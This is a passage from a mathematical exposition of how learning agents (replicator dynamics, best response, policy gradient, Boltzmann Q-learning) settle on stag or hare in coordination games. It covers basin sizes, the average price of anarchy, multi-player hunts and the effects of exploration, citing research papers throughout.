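| | Partner starts at 0.85 | Partner starts at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Start (*x*, *y*) | 0.50, 0.85 | 0.50, 0.75 |
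| | 0.60, 0.81 | 0.52, 0.70 |
| One agent reaches 2/3 | 0.67, 0.80 | 0.53, 0.67 |
| | 0.80, 0.84 | 0.51, 0.60 |
| | 0.90, 0.92 | 0.37, 0.40 |
| End | 1, 1 (Stag) | 0, 0 (Hare) |

In both runs, the partner's probability of playing Stag starts above 2/3 and the first agent's starts below it. Stag therefore pays better for the first agent, whose probability rises, while Hare pays better for the partner, whose probability falls. The outcome depends on which of them reaches 2/3 first. In the first run, the first agent reaches it when its partner has dropped only to 0.80, and from then on Stag pays better for both. In the second run, the partner falls to 2/3 when the first agent has climbed only to 0.53. Hare then pays better for both, and the first agent's probability falls again.

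So even in the run that ends at Hare, the first agent initially becomes more likely to hunt the stag. Someone who saw only that agent's early progress could not tell the two runs apart.

Neither pair could have gone round in circles instead. Subtract 3 from both of a hunter's payoffs against a partner who plays Stag. As with the bonus of 100, this changes no slope. The game now pays both hunters 1 at Stag, 2 at Hare and nothing for a mismatch, so the two always earn the same, and their shared expected payoff is

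Φ = *xy* + 2(1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)

The slope of Φ in *x* is 3*y* − 2, and its slope in *y* is 3*x* − 2. Each agent learns by moving uphill on Φ, so Φ rises until *x* and *y* stop changing. Panageas and Piliouras use a function of this kind, called a potential, to prove that the replicator dynamics converge in a wide class of coordination games.

Φ equals 1 at Stag, 2 at Hare and 2/3 at the saddle between them. The pair therefore climbs a landscape where Hare is the higher peak, even though the hunters earn twice as much at Stag in the original game. Some pairs still reach Stag, but only because the learners climb whichever slope they start on rather than looking for the highest peak.

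### How much of the square leads to Stag

The area under the boundary curve is the share of starting points that lead to Hare. Panageas and Piliouras worked it out exactly:

- Hare: (9 + 2√3π)/27 ≈ 0.7364
- Stag: (18 − 2√3π)/27 ≈ 0.2636

The saddle and the paths that lead to it have no area, so a random start almost never falls on them. The paper's stag hunt pays 5 where the running example pays 4, and 4 where it pays 3. Both payoffs are 1 higher and apply only when the partner plays Stag, so the equation and the areas are the same for both games.

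The starting points divide as follows:

| Start | Share of the square | Leads to Stag | Leads to Hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both above 2/3 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0 |
| Both below 2/3 | 0.444 | 0 | 0.444 |
| On opposite sides | 0.444 | 0.152 | 0.292 |
| All | 1 | 0.264 | 0.736 |

Among starts where both agents agree on the better action, the odds are 4 to 1 for Hare. Including the mixed starts, roughly a third of which end at Stag, lowers the odds to about 2.8 to 1.

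For other thresholds the boundary usually has no such simple formula, but straight lines can bound it. In the running example the curve bulges outwards, so it lies below its tangent at the saddle, the line *x* + *y* = 4/3, and above the two straight segments that join the saddle to (0, 1) and (1, 0). The area beyond the tangent is 2/9 and the area beyond the segments is 1/3, so Stag's share is between 0.222 and 0.333. Panageas and Piliouras use polygons to bound average performance in a whole family of coordination games. Rewritten in terms of the threshold p*, their bounds put Stag's share between 2(1 − p*)² and 1 − p* when p* is at least 1/2. Both bounds approach 0 as p* approaches 1, so Stag's share does too.

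Wang and colleagues trained Q-learners on three games, with thresholds of 3/4, 7/8 and 11/12. The bounds imply that 12.5% to 25% of starting points lead to Stag in the mildest game, 3.1% to 12.5% in the middle one and 1.4% to 8.3% in the harshest. The trained agents reached Stag in 25.4%, 8.6% and 0% of runs. The first and last figures fall slightly outside the ranges, which is unsurprising because the agents follow a different learning rule and do not start uniformly over the square. But the decline across the three games is about what the replicator dynamics predict.

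### The average price of anarchy

The areas also give an expected payoff. If a pair starts at a uniformly random point of the square, its total payoff once learning has finished averages

0.2636 × 8 + 0.7364 × 4 ≈ 5.05

out of a possible 8. A pair that always reached Hare would get 4, so about a quarter of the possible gain over Hare survives.

Computer scientists usually measure such losses with the price of anarchy, the best possible total divided by the total at the worst equilibrium. In the running example it is 8/4 = 2. This ratio doesn't depend on how often learners reach the worst equilibrium. Panageas and Piliouras therefore propose an *average* price of anarchy, which replaces the total at the worst equilibrium with the average total over all equilibria, each weighted by the size of its basin. In the running example it is 8/5.05 ≈ 1.58.

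The two measures can be very far apart. In a coordination game that pays both players 1 for matching on one action, *w* for matching on the other and nothing for a mismatch, the price of anarchy is 1,000 when *w* is 1,000. Yet Panageas and Piliouras prove that the largest average price of anarchy over all such games is between about 1.15 and 1.21. The average stays low because the bad equilibrium's basin shrinks as *w* grows, so learners seldom end there. In these games, the better equilibrium is also the safer one. When the safer equilibrium is the worse one, as in the stag hunt, the same method shows that learners usually end at the worse one.

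Even so, in games with the running example's slopes and no negative payoffs, the average price of anarchy cannot exceed 1/0.2636 ≈ 3.8, because 26% of the starting points lead to the best total. Adding the bonus of 100 whenever the partner plays Stag raises the best total to 208 and the price of anarchy from 2 to 52, but it raises the average price of anarchy only to 3.6.

The bonus also shows that both measures have a weakness, because they change even when the learning stays the same. The games below all have the same equation, boundary and areas.

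| Payoff to each: both Stag, both Hare | Average total | Best total | Average price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 (running example) | 5.05 | 8 | 1.58 |
| 5 and 2 (Panageas and Piliouras) | 5.58 | 10 | 1.79 |
| 1 and 2 (matching game, *w* = 2) | 3.47 | 4 | 1.15 |
| 1.5 and −0.5 (running example less 2.5) | 0.05 | 3 | 55 |

In the third row, Hare is the better equilibrium, so the large Hare basin counts as a success. In the last row, we only moved the zero point of the payoff scale, but the ratio is 35 times as large as in the first row because the average total is close to zero.

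Piliouras, who helped introduce the average price of anarchy, now criticizes it. He and his colleagues prove that, without the usual restriction to non-negative cost coefficients, both versions of the measure can grow without limit in simple congestion games, even if all costs remain positive. They trace the problem to payoff shifts that do not affect how agents learn, and recommend studying the outcomes whose basins have positive size instead. These shifts do not change a basin's share of the square, but measuring how bad a failure is still requires payoffs with a meaningful zero.

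Measuring the basins by area treats every pair of starting probabilities as equally likely. Panageas and Piliouras make this assumption to represent ignorance about the agents' initial beliefs, and note that any other distribution could be used instead. The choice of distribution greatly affects the results. If both agents always start between 0.4 and 0.6, every pair ends at Hare and the average total is 4. If the two agents share a single policy whose starting value is uniform between 0 and 1, they move along the diagonal, and a third of the pairs reach Stag.

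### Three notions that often pass for one

Panageas and Piliouras describe the risk-dominant equilibrium as the one with the largest basin of attraction. In the running example this is harmless, since Hare has both properties. Zhang and Hofbauer (2015), in *Equilibrium selection via replicator dynamics in 2 × 2 coordination games*, compare risk dominance with two notions that depend on the learning process:

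- An equilibrium is basin-dominant if it has the largest basin under the replicator dynamics.
- It is centroid-dominant if the replicator dynamics lead to it from the centre of the square, where both players choose each action with probability 1/2.

Centroid dominance concerns a single starting point, but that point is important for learning agents because an agent that knows nothing yet may well try its actions about equally often.

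The three can part company when the players have different payoffs. Zhang (2012), in *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection*, works out the details. Let *q* be the probability of Stag that player 1 needs from player 2 before Stag pays better, and let *p* be the probability that player 2 needs from player 1. After a change in the unit of time, the equations are

*x*′ = *x*(1 − *x*)(*y* − *q*)

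*y*′ = *cy*(1 − *y*)(*x* − *p*)

The new number *c*, which compares the players' stakes, is the sum of player 2's two deviation losses divided by the sum of player 1's. Multiplying all of player 2's payoffs by ten also multiplies *c* by ten, but leaves both thresholds, and so both players' best replies, unchanged. Risk dominance doesn't depend on *c* either, since stag is risk-dominant whenever *p* + *q* is below 1.

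If the stakes are equal, *c* is 1 and all three notions agree. On the line *x* + *y* = 1, which cuts the square in half through the centre, *x*(1 − *x*) equals *y*(1 − *y*), so the sum *x* + *y* changes at the rate *x*(1 − *x*)(1 − *p* − *q*). If *p* + *q* is above 1, the sum falls everywhere on the line except at its ends. Pairs can then cross the line only towards Hare, so Hare's basin contains the whole lower half of the square, the centre and some of the upper half. If *p* + *q* is below 1, Stag's basin contains the whole upper half, the centre and some of the lower half. Every symmetric game has equal stakes, which is why the three notions are easy to confuse.

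Zhang's example of a split has *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.6. One way to get these thresholds is to give player 1 deviation losses of 4 at Stag and 6 at Hare, and to keep player 2's losses in the proportion 7 to 3. Only the size of player 2's stakes then differs between the two columns:

| | *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 2's losses at Stag and at Hare | 3.5 and 1.5 | 0.7 and 0.3 |
| Products of losses at Stag and at Hare | 14 and 9 | 2.8 and 1.8 |
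| Risk-dominant | Stag | Stag |
| Reached from the centre | Stag | Hare |
| Larger basin | Stag | Hare |

From the centre, the players start off in opposite directions. Player 2 plays Stag half the time, less than the 0.6 player 1 needs, so player 1 moves towards Hare. Player 1 also plays Stag half the time, which is more than the 0.3 player 2 needs, so player 2 moves towards Stag. With *c* = 0.5, player 2 reaches 0.6 while player 1 is still at 0.44, and player 1 turns back towards Stag. With *c* = 0.1, player 2 learns too slowly and has only reached 0.52 when player 1 falls to 0.3, so both go on to Hare. Zhang's formula puts the switch between these outcomes at *c* ≈ 0.245.

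The player with more at stake receives stronger signals, adapts faster and so has more influence on the outcome. As *c* approaches zero, player 2 hardly changes its strategy while player 1 settles on an action, and the boundary flattens into the line *y* = *q*. Player 1's threshold alone then determines which basin is larger.

A difference in step sizes has the same effect on the equations as a difference in stakes. Even in the symmetric stag hunt, giving one agent a larger step size than the other moves the boundary away from the curve derived above, although the payoffs stay the same.

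Zhang and Hofbauer prove two general results for games with two players and two actions. An equilibrium that is both risk-dominant and centroid-dominant must have the larger basin, and the equilibrium with the larger basin is always risk-dominant, centroid-dominant or both. This makes it possible to identify the larger basin in many games without computing an area. In the lopsided concert game of Leonardos and Piliouras, the second player's favourite is risk-dominant, and it is centroid-dominant because the path from the centre leads to it, so it has the larger basin.

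When the risk-dominant equilibrium is not the one reached from the centre, the theorem does not determine which of the two has the larger basin. Zhang's numerical work suggests that it is usually the one reached from the centre. For *c* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1, Zhang drew the curve of games in which the two basins are equal in size, and both times it lay very close to the curve of games in which the centre is exactly on the boundary.

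## How the basin depends on the learning rule and the size of the game

Under the replicator dynamics, 26.4% of the starting points in the running example lead to Stag. Other learning rules have the same stable equilibria but a different boundary between their basins. In games with more actions, two reasonable rules can lead to different equilibria from almost every starting point. In games with more players, the Stag basin can shrink to almost nothing regardless of the learning rule.

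### Four rules in one game

The learning rules can lead to different outcomes only when the agents start on opposite sides of 2/3. Suppose the first agent starts below it at *x* and its partner starts above it at *y*. As before, whichever agent reaches 2/3 first decides the outcome.

**Continuous best response.** Each agent moves steadily towards the action that is currently best, at a speed equal to its remaining distance. The first agent heads for 1, so its distance from 1 shrinks from 1 − *x* by some factor *s*, which falls over time. The partner heads for 0, so its probability shrinks from *y* by the same factor. The first agent reaches 2/3 when *s* = 1/(3(1 − *x*)), and the partner reaches it when *s* = 2/(3*y*). Since *s* starts at 1 and falls, the larger of these values comes first, and the pair ends at Stag if

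*y* > 2(1 − *x*)

This boundary is a straight line from the saddle to the point (1/2, 1). It cuts off a triangle of area 1/36, and reversing the agents' roles gives a second triangle of the same area. Adding the square where both agents start above 2/3 gives a total area of 1/9 + 2/36 = 1/6.

Under **plain gradient ascent**, the speeds are *x*′ = 3*y* − 2 and *y*′ = 3*x* − 2. If *a* = *x* − 2/3 and *b* = *y* − 2/3, then *a*′ = 3*b* and *b*′ = 3*a*, so the sum *a* + *b* grows exponentially and keeps its sign. The boundary is therefore the line where the sum is zero, *x* + *y* = 4/3. The region above it is a triangle with two sides of length 2/3 and an area of 2/9.

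**Softmax policy gradient.** Most trained agents do not adjust a probability directly. They adjust a score for each action, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, derive the average motion of such an agent under Reinforce. For one round of the stag hunt it is proportional to

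*x*²(1 − *x*)²(3*y* − 2)

One factor of *x*(1 − *x*) comes from the gradient with respect to the scores. The other comes from softmax, which turns a change in the scores into a smaller change in probability when the agent is nearly certain. The replicator dynamics have only one such factor. A natural policy gradient removes the extra factor by correcting for how softmax distorts distances. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) uses this to recover the replicator rule from a softmax policy.

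Dividing one agent's equation by the other's and integrating, as for the replicator dynamics, shows that the boundary consists of the points on opposite sides of 2/3 where

2/*x* + 1/(1 − *x*) + ln((1 − *x*)/*x*)

has the same value for *x* and for *y*. The area has no simple formula, but numerical integration gives 0.298 for Stag.

| Rule | Partner needs, if first agent starts at 0.4 | at 0.5 | at 0.6 | Stag's share of the square |
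|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | impossible | impossible | 0.80 | 0.167 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.222 |
| Replicator | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.264 |
| Softmax policy gradient | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.298 |

A pair that starts at 0.5 and 0.82 therefore learns to hunt the hare under the first two rules and the stag under the last two.

The order depends on how fast a confident agent changes its strategy. In a pair where one agent hunts stag with probability 0.5 and its partner with probability 0.9, best response lowers the partner's probability at a speed of 0.9 and raises the first agent's at only 0.5, because the partner has further to go. Under gradient ascent, confidence doesn't affect the speed. Under the replicator dynamics, the factor *x*(1 − *x*) is 0.25 for the first agent and 0.09 for its partner. Softmax squares these factors, which makes the ratio nearly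 8 to 1. The confident stag hunter then changes little, which gives the other agent time to catch up.

For any threshold p* of at least 1/2, the same derivations give Stag a share of (1 − p*)²/p* under best response and 2(1 − p*)² under gradient ascent. As p* approaches 1, both shares shrink to 0, and the ratio of the gradient-ascent share to the best-response share rises to 2.

In the running example, none of the four rules makes Stag the more likely outcome from a random start. In *Beating Price of Anarchy and Gradient Descent without Regret in Potential Games*, Sakos, Leonardos and colleagues (2024) study a family of rules that includes gradient descent and the replicator dynamics. They prove that every rule in the family converges to equilibria in potential games, a class that includes the stag hunt, but each equilibrium's basin depends on the rule.

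Changing a learning rule's settings can also move the boundary between basins. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) finds that the speed at which agents revise their policies can change the basins in a repeated game without changing the equilibria. Rules that take the partner's learning into account can move the boundary too. Shcherbinin and colleagues used this approach to raise Stag's share from 27.0% to 42.6%.

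### Why some theorems find no difference

*Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules* (Golman and Page, 2009) states that in symmetric games with two actions, the basins are the same under a wide range of rules, including best response and the replicator dynamics. This result is consistent with the table above because it concerns a single large population whose members meet at random. Both players in every encounter come from that population, so one number, the fraction that hunts the stag, describes them both. When the fraction is above 2/3, Stag has the higher expected payoff and the fraction rises; below 2/3, it falls. The rules can differ only in how fast the fraction moves, so Stag's basin is the top third of the range under all of them.

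Two agents that share one policy have the same probability of playing Stag, but separately trained agents usually start with different probabilities. When one starts above 2/3 and the other below, best response leads to Stag from an eighth of the starting points, gradient ascent from a quarter, the replicator dynamics from about 34% and softmax policy gradient from about 42%.

### How a third action can separate the rules

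With three actions, the learning rule affects the basins even in a single population, though often the effect is small. Golman and Page analyze a three-action coordination game from experiments with human subjects, in which the basins under best response and the replicator dynamics differ only slightly. They differ because best response spreads only the current best action, while the replicator dynamics can spread any action that earns more than average. That includes the second-best action, which may then become the best.

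Golman and Page then construct games in which the sliver grows to cover nearly everything. They use a parameter that makes some payoffs extreme, and with that parameter at 5 the payoffs to the row player are:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −5 | −0.2 |
| B | −123 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone playing A is an equilibrium, and so is everyone playing B, which gives twice the payoff. C is not an equilibrium, because a player can get 2 by switching to B.

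Suppose a third of the population starts with each action. A then earns −1.4 on average, B earns about −39.7 and C earns 0. Under best response, the population moves towards C, and the shares of A and B shrink in proportion. B's payoff is so low only because of the A players. Once they make up less than 1.6% of the population, B's payoff rises above zero, B becomes the best response and the population ends up at B. A never becomes the best response, because there are still as many B players as A players, and each B player lowers A's payoff five times as much as an A player raises it.

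Under the replicator dynamics, a strategy spreads when it earns more than the population average, which B's losses lower to about −13.7. A earns less than C but far more than the average, so A and C both spread while B's share collapses. Once B is nearly gone, A earns more than C as long as A's share is above about a sixth, and the population ends at A.

Golman and Page call C a misleading action, meaning one that looks good at first and becomes less attractive as the population changes. Neither rule leads the population to settle on C, but the initial movement towards it gives a small difference between the rules time to build up. As the parameter grows, best response leads to B and the replicator dynamics lead to A from almost every starting point, so the share of starting points where their predictions agree shrinks towards zero.

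Golman and Page also prove a condition that such games must meet, which they corrected in an erratum. The original article said that if the overlap vanishes, the action of every strict equilibrium is almost never the best response at the start. The corrected theorem covers only equilibria that are uniformly evolutionarily stable. The strategy in such an equilibrium outperforms every nearby alternative, and the neighbourhood in which it does so does not shrink to nothing as the payoffs become more extreme. A is stable in this sense, but B is not, because fewer and fewer A players are enough to make B the worse choice. The correction does not affect the example or the result that its overlap vanishes.

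In *Learning by replicator and best-response*, Castro (2016) identifies games where this cannot happen. Suppose a game has an unstable equilibrium in which players use every action, and the replicator dynamics lead away from it into the region around a stable pure equilibrium where that equilibrium's action is best. The two rules must then agree on a substantial set of starting points. When three actions all pay the same for a match and less for any mismatch, the basins coincide exactly. Castro shows that Golman and Page's game has no equilibrium that mixes all three actions, although they say in passing that it does. A direct calculation confirms Castro's result for the payoffs above. A fully mixed equilibrium does not by itself guarantee that the rules agree, since Castro constructs a second family of games with a stable fully mixed equilibrium in which a pure equilibrium's basin vanishes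 under the replicator dynamics but not under best response.

One also cannot predict where a mix of two learning rules will lead from where each rule leads alone. In *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up* (2010), Golman builds a five-action game with three stable equilibria. When agents copy only the best-performing action, nearly every starting point leads to the first equilibrium. Under the replicator dynamics, nearly every starting point leads to the second. If agents mix the two rules, nearly every starting point leads to the third, no matter how rarely they use one of them. The cause is again an action that is best only temporarily.

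These examples are extreme, and Golman and Page concede that their three-action games are unlikely to arise in the real world. Still, the examples rule out a general theorem that the learning rule hardly matters.

### Several ways to hunt together

The same mechanism appears in games closer to the stag hunt. In *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt Games With Multiple Actions* (2009), Golman and Page compare individual learners, who best respond to what the population is doing, with cultural learners, who copy people doing better than they are. This copying produces the replicator dynamics.

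The basic version has one safe action, like hunting hare, and several cooperative ones, like hunting different kinds of large game. The payoff from each cooperative action rises as more people choose it. In the paper's example, the safe action yields 3, and each of two cooperative actions yields 1 plus 5 times the fraction of the population that chooses it. A cooperative action yields more than the safe one when more than 40% of the population chooses it, and yields 6 if everyone does.

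Suppose 39% choose the first cooperative action, 30% the second and 31% the safe one. The payoffs are 2.95, 2.5 and 3. Individual learners all move towards the safe action, and cooperation dies out. Among cultural learners, the first cooperative action gains followers because its payoff is above the population average of about 2.83, and it passes 40% and takes over. Golman and Page prove that, in their model, cultural learners reach a given cooperative equilibrium from every starting point that leads individual learners there, and from some others. With only one cooperative action, the game has just two actions, so the two rules behave alike.

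The gap widens if some attempts at cooperation invite exploitation. Golman and Page add a predatory action that robs people who cooperate naively. One version, with its payoff parameter set at 10, is:

| | Against safe | Against cooperative | Against predatory | Against naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cooperative | 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Predatory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Naive | 0 | 0 | −100 | 0 |

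When a quarter of the population starts on each action, predation earns 25, cooperation 3.5 and the safe action 2. Individual learners turn to predation, and the other three groups shrink together. By the time the naive are too few to be worth robbing, each of those groups has fallen to 2% of the population. Cooperation then pays only 1.2, so everyone turns to the safe action and earns 2. For cultural learners, the predators' gains and the victims' losses cancel in the average payoff, which is about 1.4. Cooperation earns well above that average from the start, so it keeps growing and ends up paying everyone 11.

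The learning rule matters more as the payoffs grow. When the rewards for cooperation and predation both increase without limit, with predation growing faster, cultural learners almost always end up cooperating, while individual learners almost never do. Golman and Page attribute this to the "greediness" of best response, which rewards only the top action, because a new attempt at cooperation is rarely the top action.

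Adding ways to cooperate can also make cooperation less likely. If the safe payoff is above 3, then as the number of potentially cooperative actions grows, both kinds of learner end at the safe action from almost every starting point, because the population is spread too thinly for any one cooperative action to become common. Protecting a naive action from predators can also lead cultural learners to the safe action from some starting points where they previously learned to cooperate. The newly protected action raises the average payoff, so another cooperative action whose payoff was just above the average falls below it.

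Copying can lead to a worse equilibrium than best response does. In the game with actions A, B and C, the replicator dynamics lead to the equilibrium that pays 1, while best response leads to the one that pays 2.

### More hunters

Adding players makes Stag harder to reach in a more straightforward way. Suppose *N* hunters go out, and the stag escapes unless all of them hunt it. Keep the payoffs of the running example: Stag pays 4 if everyone else also chooses it and 0 otherwise, while Hare pays 3 if everyone else chooses Stag and 2 otherwise. Stag is then the better choice if the chance that *all* the others choose it is above 2/3. If each of them independently does so with probability *y*, this requires

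*y*^(*N* − 1) > 2/3, or *y* > (2/3)^(1/(*N* − 1))

| Hunters | Each must play Stag with probability above | Stag's share if all start with the same probability | Stag's share if each starts at an independent random probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 33.3% | 17% to 30%, depending on the rule |
| 5 | 0.904 | 9.6% | at most 0.41% |
| 10 | 0.956 | 4.4% | less than one in 170 million |

The limits in the last column hold for all four rules. Suppose that, at the start, no hunter has a better than 2/3 chance that all the others will turn up. Hare is then better for everyone, so every hunter's probability of turning up falls, and Hare stays better. The group can therefore reach Stag only if at least one hunter starts with a chance above 2/3. For five hunters, the chance that four random probabilities multiply to more than 2/3 is about 0.08%, so the chance that this holds for at least one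 of the five is at most about 0.4%.

Whether agents share a policy matters far more when there are more players. Ten copies of one policy with a random starting value have a 4.4% chance of learning to hunt the stag, while ten separate agents have almost no chance. Ten agents that start by choosing at random are even less likely to learn it than two would be, because each agent's nine partners all choose Stag in only one round out of 512 on average.

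### Testing a single starting point

In larger games the boundary usually has no formula, but we may still be able to tell where a particular starting point leads. In *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics*, Daisuke Hirota gives a test that computes a number *E* from only the payoffs and the starting probabilities. If *E* is positive, the replicator dynamics are certain to reach the chosen equilibrium.

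The idea is that one player's head start can make up for another's handicap. In the running example, with Stag as the target, a player who starts above 2/3 earns a credit and one who starts below it incurs a debit. Both have the same size formula, here for a player at probability *z*:

ln((4/27) / (*z*²(1 − *z*)))

The number 4/27 is the value of *z*²(1 − *z*) at *z* = 2/3, so a player exactly at the threshold adds zero to *E*. When the pair starts at 0.5 and 0.85, the first player contributes −0.17 and the second +0.31, so *E* is +0.14 and the pair reaches Stag. When the pair starts at 0.5 and 0.75, the second player contributes only +0.05, so *E* is −0.12 and the pair reaches Hare. With two actions the test is exact, and setting *E* to zero gives the replicator boundary.

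With more actions, each player has several alternatives to the target, and their relative probabilities keep changing. The test tracks only the alternative with the highest probability relative to the target, and assumes that the opponent mixes its other actions in the least favourable way the current probabilities allow. Actual learning always does at least as well as this worst case, so a positive *E* guarantees that the players reach the target. If *E* is negative, they may or may not reach it.

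The guarantee can hold even when one player initially becomes less likely to coordinate. Hirota adds a coordination action to rock-paper-scissors and starts one player with a 10% probability of choosing it and the other with about 96%. For the second player, the coordination action is initially the worst of the four, and its probability falls at first. But *E* is about 1.18, so both players must end up coordinating.

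To see how much of a basin the test detects, Hirota generated 100 random games for each number of actions, chose a pure equilibrium in each as the target, and tried 2,000 starting points per game. A stronger version runs the test with 16 different weightings of the alternatives and accepts a starting point if it passes under any of them.

| Actions per player | Starts that reach the target | Detected by the basic test | Detected by the stronger test |
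|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.3% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| 3 | 83.2% | 47.5% | 55.4% |
| 4 | 68.1% | 7.2% | 14.0% |
| 5 | 55.9% | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| 6 | 56.9% | 0.1% | 0.7% |

In simulation, no starting point that passed the test went to a different equilibrium. But even the stronger test detects less of the basin as the number of actions grows: all of it with two actions, about two-thirds with three, a fifth with four and a twentieth with five. This is because the test assumes the worst case, which is too pessimistic when there are many alternatives.

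The test remains useful during learning because every path that leads to the target eventually passes it. With four to six actions, the stronger test took about 40% as long to detect success as a simpler check that waits until both players are past their worst-case thresholds.

For games with many players, Hirota gives a cruder condition. Applied to the hunters above, it guarantees that they settle on Stag if, for every hunter, the others' initial probabilities of choosing Hare add up to less than 1/3. If all hunters start with the same probability of choosing Stag, the condition requires that probability to exceed 0.917 for five hunters and 0.963 for ten. The true thresholds are slightly lower, at 0.904 and 0.956.

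Learning in finite steps adds some risk. Hirota simulated the rock-paper-scissors example with players who saw what each of their actions would have earned against the opponent's latest move. Over 4,000 runs at each step size, players came close to the target in the allotted time in 94.5% of runs with a step size of 1, 99.9% with 0.2, and 100% with 0.1 or less. The guarantees do not extend to players who see only the reward for the action they took, as most reinforcement learners do.

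## Exploration and random shocks

The learning equations so far track the average update and leave out exploration, in which an agent tries actions it estimates to be worse. Real agents explore, and the rewards they learn from are partly random. Steady exploration changes the learning equation, which moves the basin boundary and can remove a stable equilibrium. Even when the boundary does not move, a run of unlucky events can push learners across it.

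### How exploration moves the boundary

In Boltzmann exploration, an agent divides its value estimates by a temperature *T* and turns the results into probabilities with softmax. At a low temperature it almost always picks the action with the higher estimate, and at a high one it picks almost at random. Leonardos and Piliouras study a smooth version of Q-learning that explores in this way. In the running example, their equation becomes

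*x*′ = *x*(1 − *x*)[3*y* − 2 − *T* ln(*x*/(1 − *x*))]

with a matching equation for *y*. At *T* = 0 this is the replicator dynamics. The new term pulls each probability towards 1/2. As Garrido-Merchán notes, the equation is exact for a variant of Q-learning that updates the values of all actions at once, and only approximate for the ordinary kind, which updates the value of the action taken.

The agents come to rest where the pull of exploration balances the advantage of the better action. Each agent's resting probability rises with its partner's, so two agents with the same temperature can rest only at equal probabilities, where

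3*x* − 2 = *T* ln(*x*/(1 − *x*))

| Temperature | Stable point near Hare | Unstable point | Stable point near Stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.667 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.694 | 1.000 |
| 0.2 | 0.000 | 0.735 | 0.993 |
| 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.815 | 0.938 |
| 0.32 | 0.002 | 0.863 | 0.893 |
| 0.33 | 0.002 | none | none |
| 1 | 0.196 | none | none |

Two agents that share one policy reach the Stag side if they start above the unstable point. As the temperature rises from 0 to 0.32, that point moves up and the share of starting values that lead to Stag falls from 33% to 14%. To find where the Stag side disappears, solve the equation for *T*:

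*T* = (3*x* − 2) / ln(*x*/(1 − *x*))

For *x* above 2/3, the right side of the equation peaks at about 0.321, when *x* is about 0.878. At temperatures above that peak, the equation has no solution near Stag, and every pair ends near Hare.

Lowering the temperature afterwards does not return the agents to Stag. If a pair starts at Stag and the temperature rises slowly, its probability of playing Stag falls from 1 to 0.94 and then to 0.89. Once the temperature passes 0.321, that probability drops to about 0.002. When the temperature comes down again, the stable point near Stag reappears, but the pair is now in the other basin and settles on Hare. Raising the temperature further doesn't help, because the probability of Stag at the one remaining stable point stays below 1/2 however high the temperature, and cooling from there leads to Hare.

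A short burst of exploration may do no harm. At a temperature of 0.33, when two agents each play Stag with probability near 0.88, that probability falls by less than 0.002 per unit of time. If exploration stops while both agents' probabilities are still above 2/3, they return to Stag.

The critical level also depends on how agents explore. Many Q-learners pick an action at random with a fixed probability ε and otherwise take the action with the higher estimated value. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) gives the payoff gap between the two actions for such agents. In the running example, when both agents favour Stag, its advantage is 1 − 1.5ε, so Stag survives until ε reaches 2/3, when the agents play it only 67% of the time. Under Boltzmann exploration, Stag fails while agents still play it 88% of the time. This is because when one Boltzmann agent explores more, Stag becomes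 less attractive to its partner, who then explores more as well. Agents with a fixed ε don't have this feedback.

### Why heating favours the safer equilibrium

Leonardos and Piliouras prove that a period of exploration, even if it later stops completely, can multiply or divide the agents' final payoffs by any factor, depending on the game. The proof depends on where the resting points can lie. At rest, an agent plays Stag more than half the time only if Stag pays better, which requires its partner to play Stag more than 2/3 of the time. The partner is then also above 1/2, so the first agent must be above 2/3 too. At every resting point, then, both agents are above 2/3 or both are at or below 1/2. No continuous path of resting points connects these two regions, and strong exploration leaves resting points only in the lower region.

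The argument holds even if only one agent explores. Against a partner who always plays Stag, an agent at temperature *T* plays Stag with odds of e^(1/*T*) to 1. When *T* exceeds 1/ln 2 (about 1.44), these odds fall below 2 to 1 and the partner does better with Hare. A single explorer needs more than four times the temperature that two explorers do, but the lasting effect is the same.

Leonardos and Piliouras tested exploration schedules in a stag hunt that pays an agent 3 when both choose Stag, 2 for Hare against Stag, 1.5 when both choose Hare, and 0 for Stag against Hare. Some agents started with high exploration and reduced it to zero. Others started with low exploration, explored heavily in the middle of training and then stopped. Every combination of these schedules ended at Hare, wherever the agents started.

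In the twin games where a lone stag hunter gets 1.5, Stag is the safer action and heating has the opposite effect. Against a partner who plays Hare with probability *z*, Hare's advantage over Stag is 1.5*z* − 1, which is half of 3*z* − 2, so the critical temperature is half as high as in the running example. The Hare equilibrium disappears at a temperature of about 0.161, and heating moves pairs that were stuck there to Stag. Exploration can also help in larger games. Leonardos and Piliouras tested a game with ten ways to match, where the best match is also the safest, and started agents near each of the 100 pairs of actions. Every run reached the best match, worth 10, after strong exploration, while the average payoff with weaker exploration was 8.56.

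If the players' thresholds lie on opposite sides of 1/2, as in the concert game, the resting points form a connected surface, and the timing of each agent's exploration matters. When Leonardos and Piliouras kept one agent's exploration schedule fixed and changed the other's, the agents settled on different concerts. The outcome is easier to predict when both players have the same noise level and it falls gradually from a very high value. *Sampling logit equilibrium and endogenous payoff distortion* (2026) cites a 2005 theorem by Theodore Turocy that, in any coordination game with two players and two actions, the path of resting points starting at random play ends at the risk-dominant equilibrium. The 2026 paper proves a similar result, under certain conditions, for players who respond to a small sample of what others do.

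The proof by Leonardos and Piliouras counts only the square where both agents start above 2/3, so it understates how much exploration can lower payoffs. The square covers 11.1% of the starting points and the full Stag basin covers 26.4%, so more than half of the pairs that heating moves from Stag to Hare start outside the square. In their game with *M* = 1,000, a pair's total payoff is 4,000 at Stag and 4 at Hare. Averaged over random starts, heating therefore lowers a pair's total payoff by about 1,053, compared with 444 if only the square is counted.

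### Rare errors in a population

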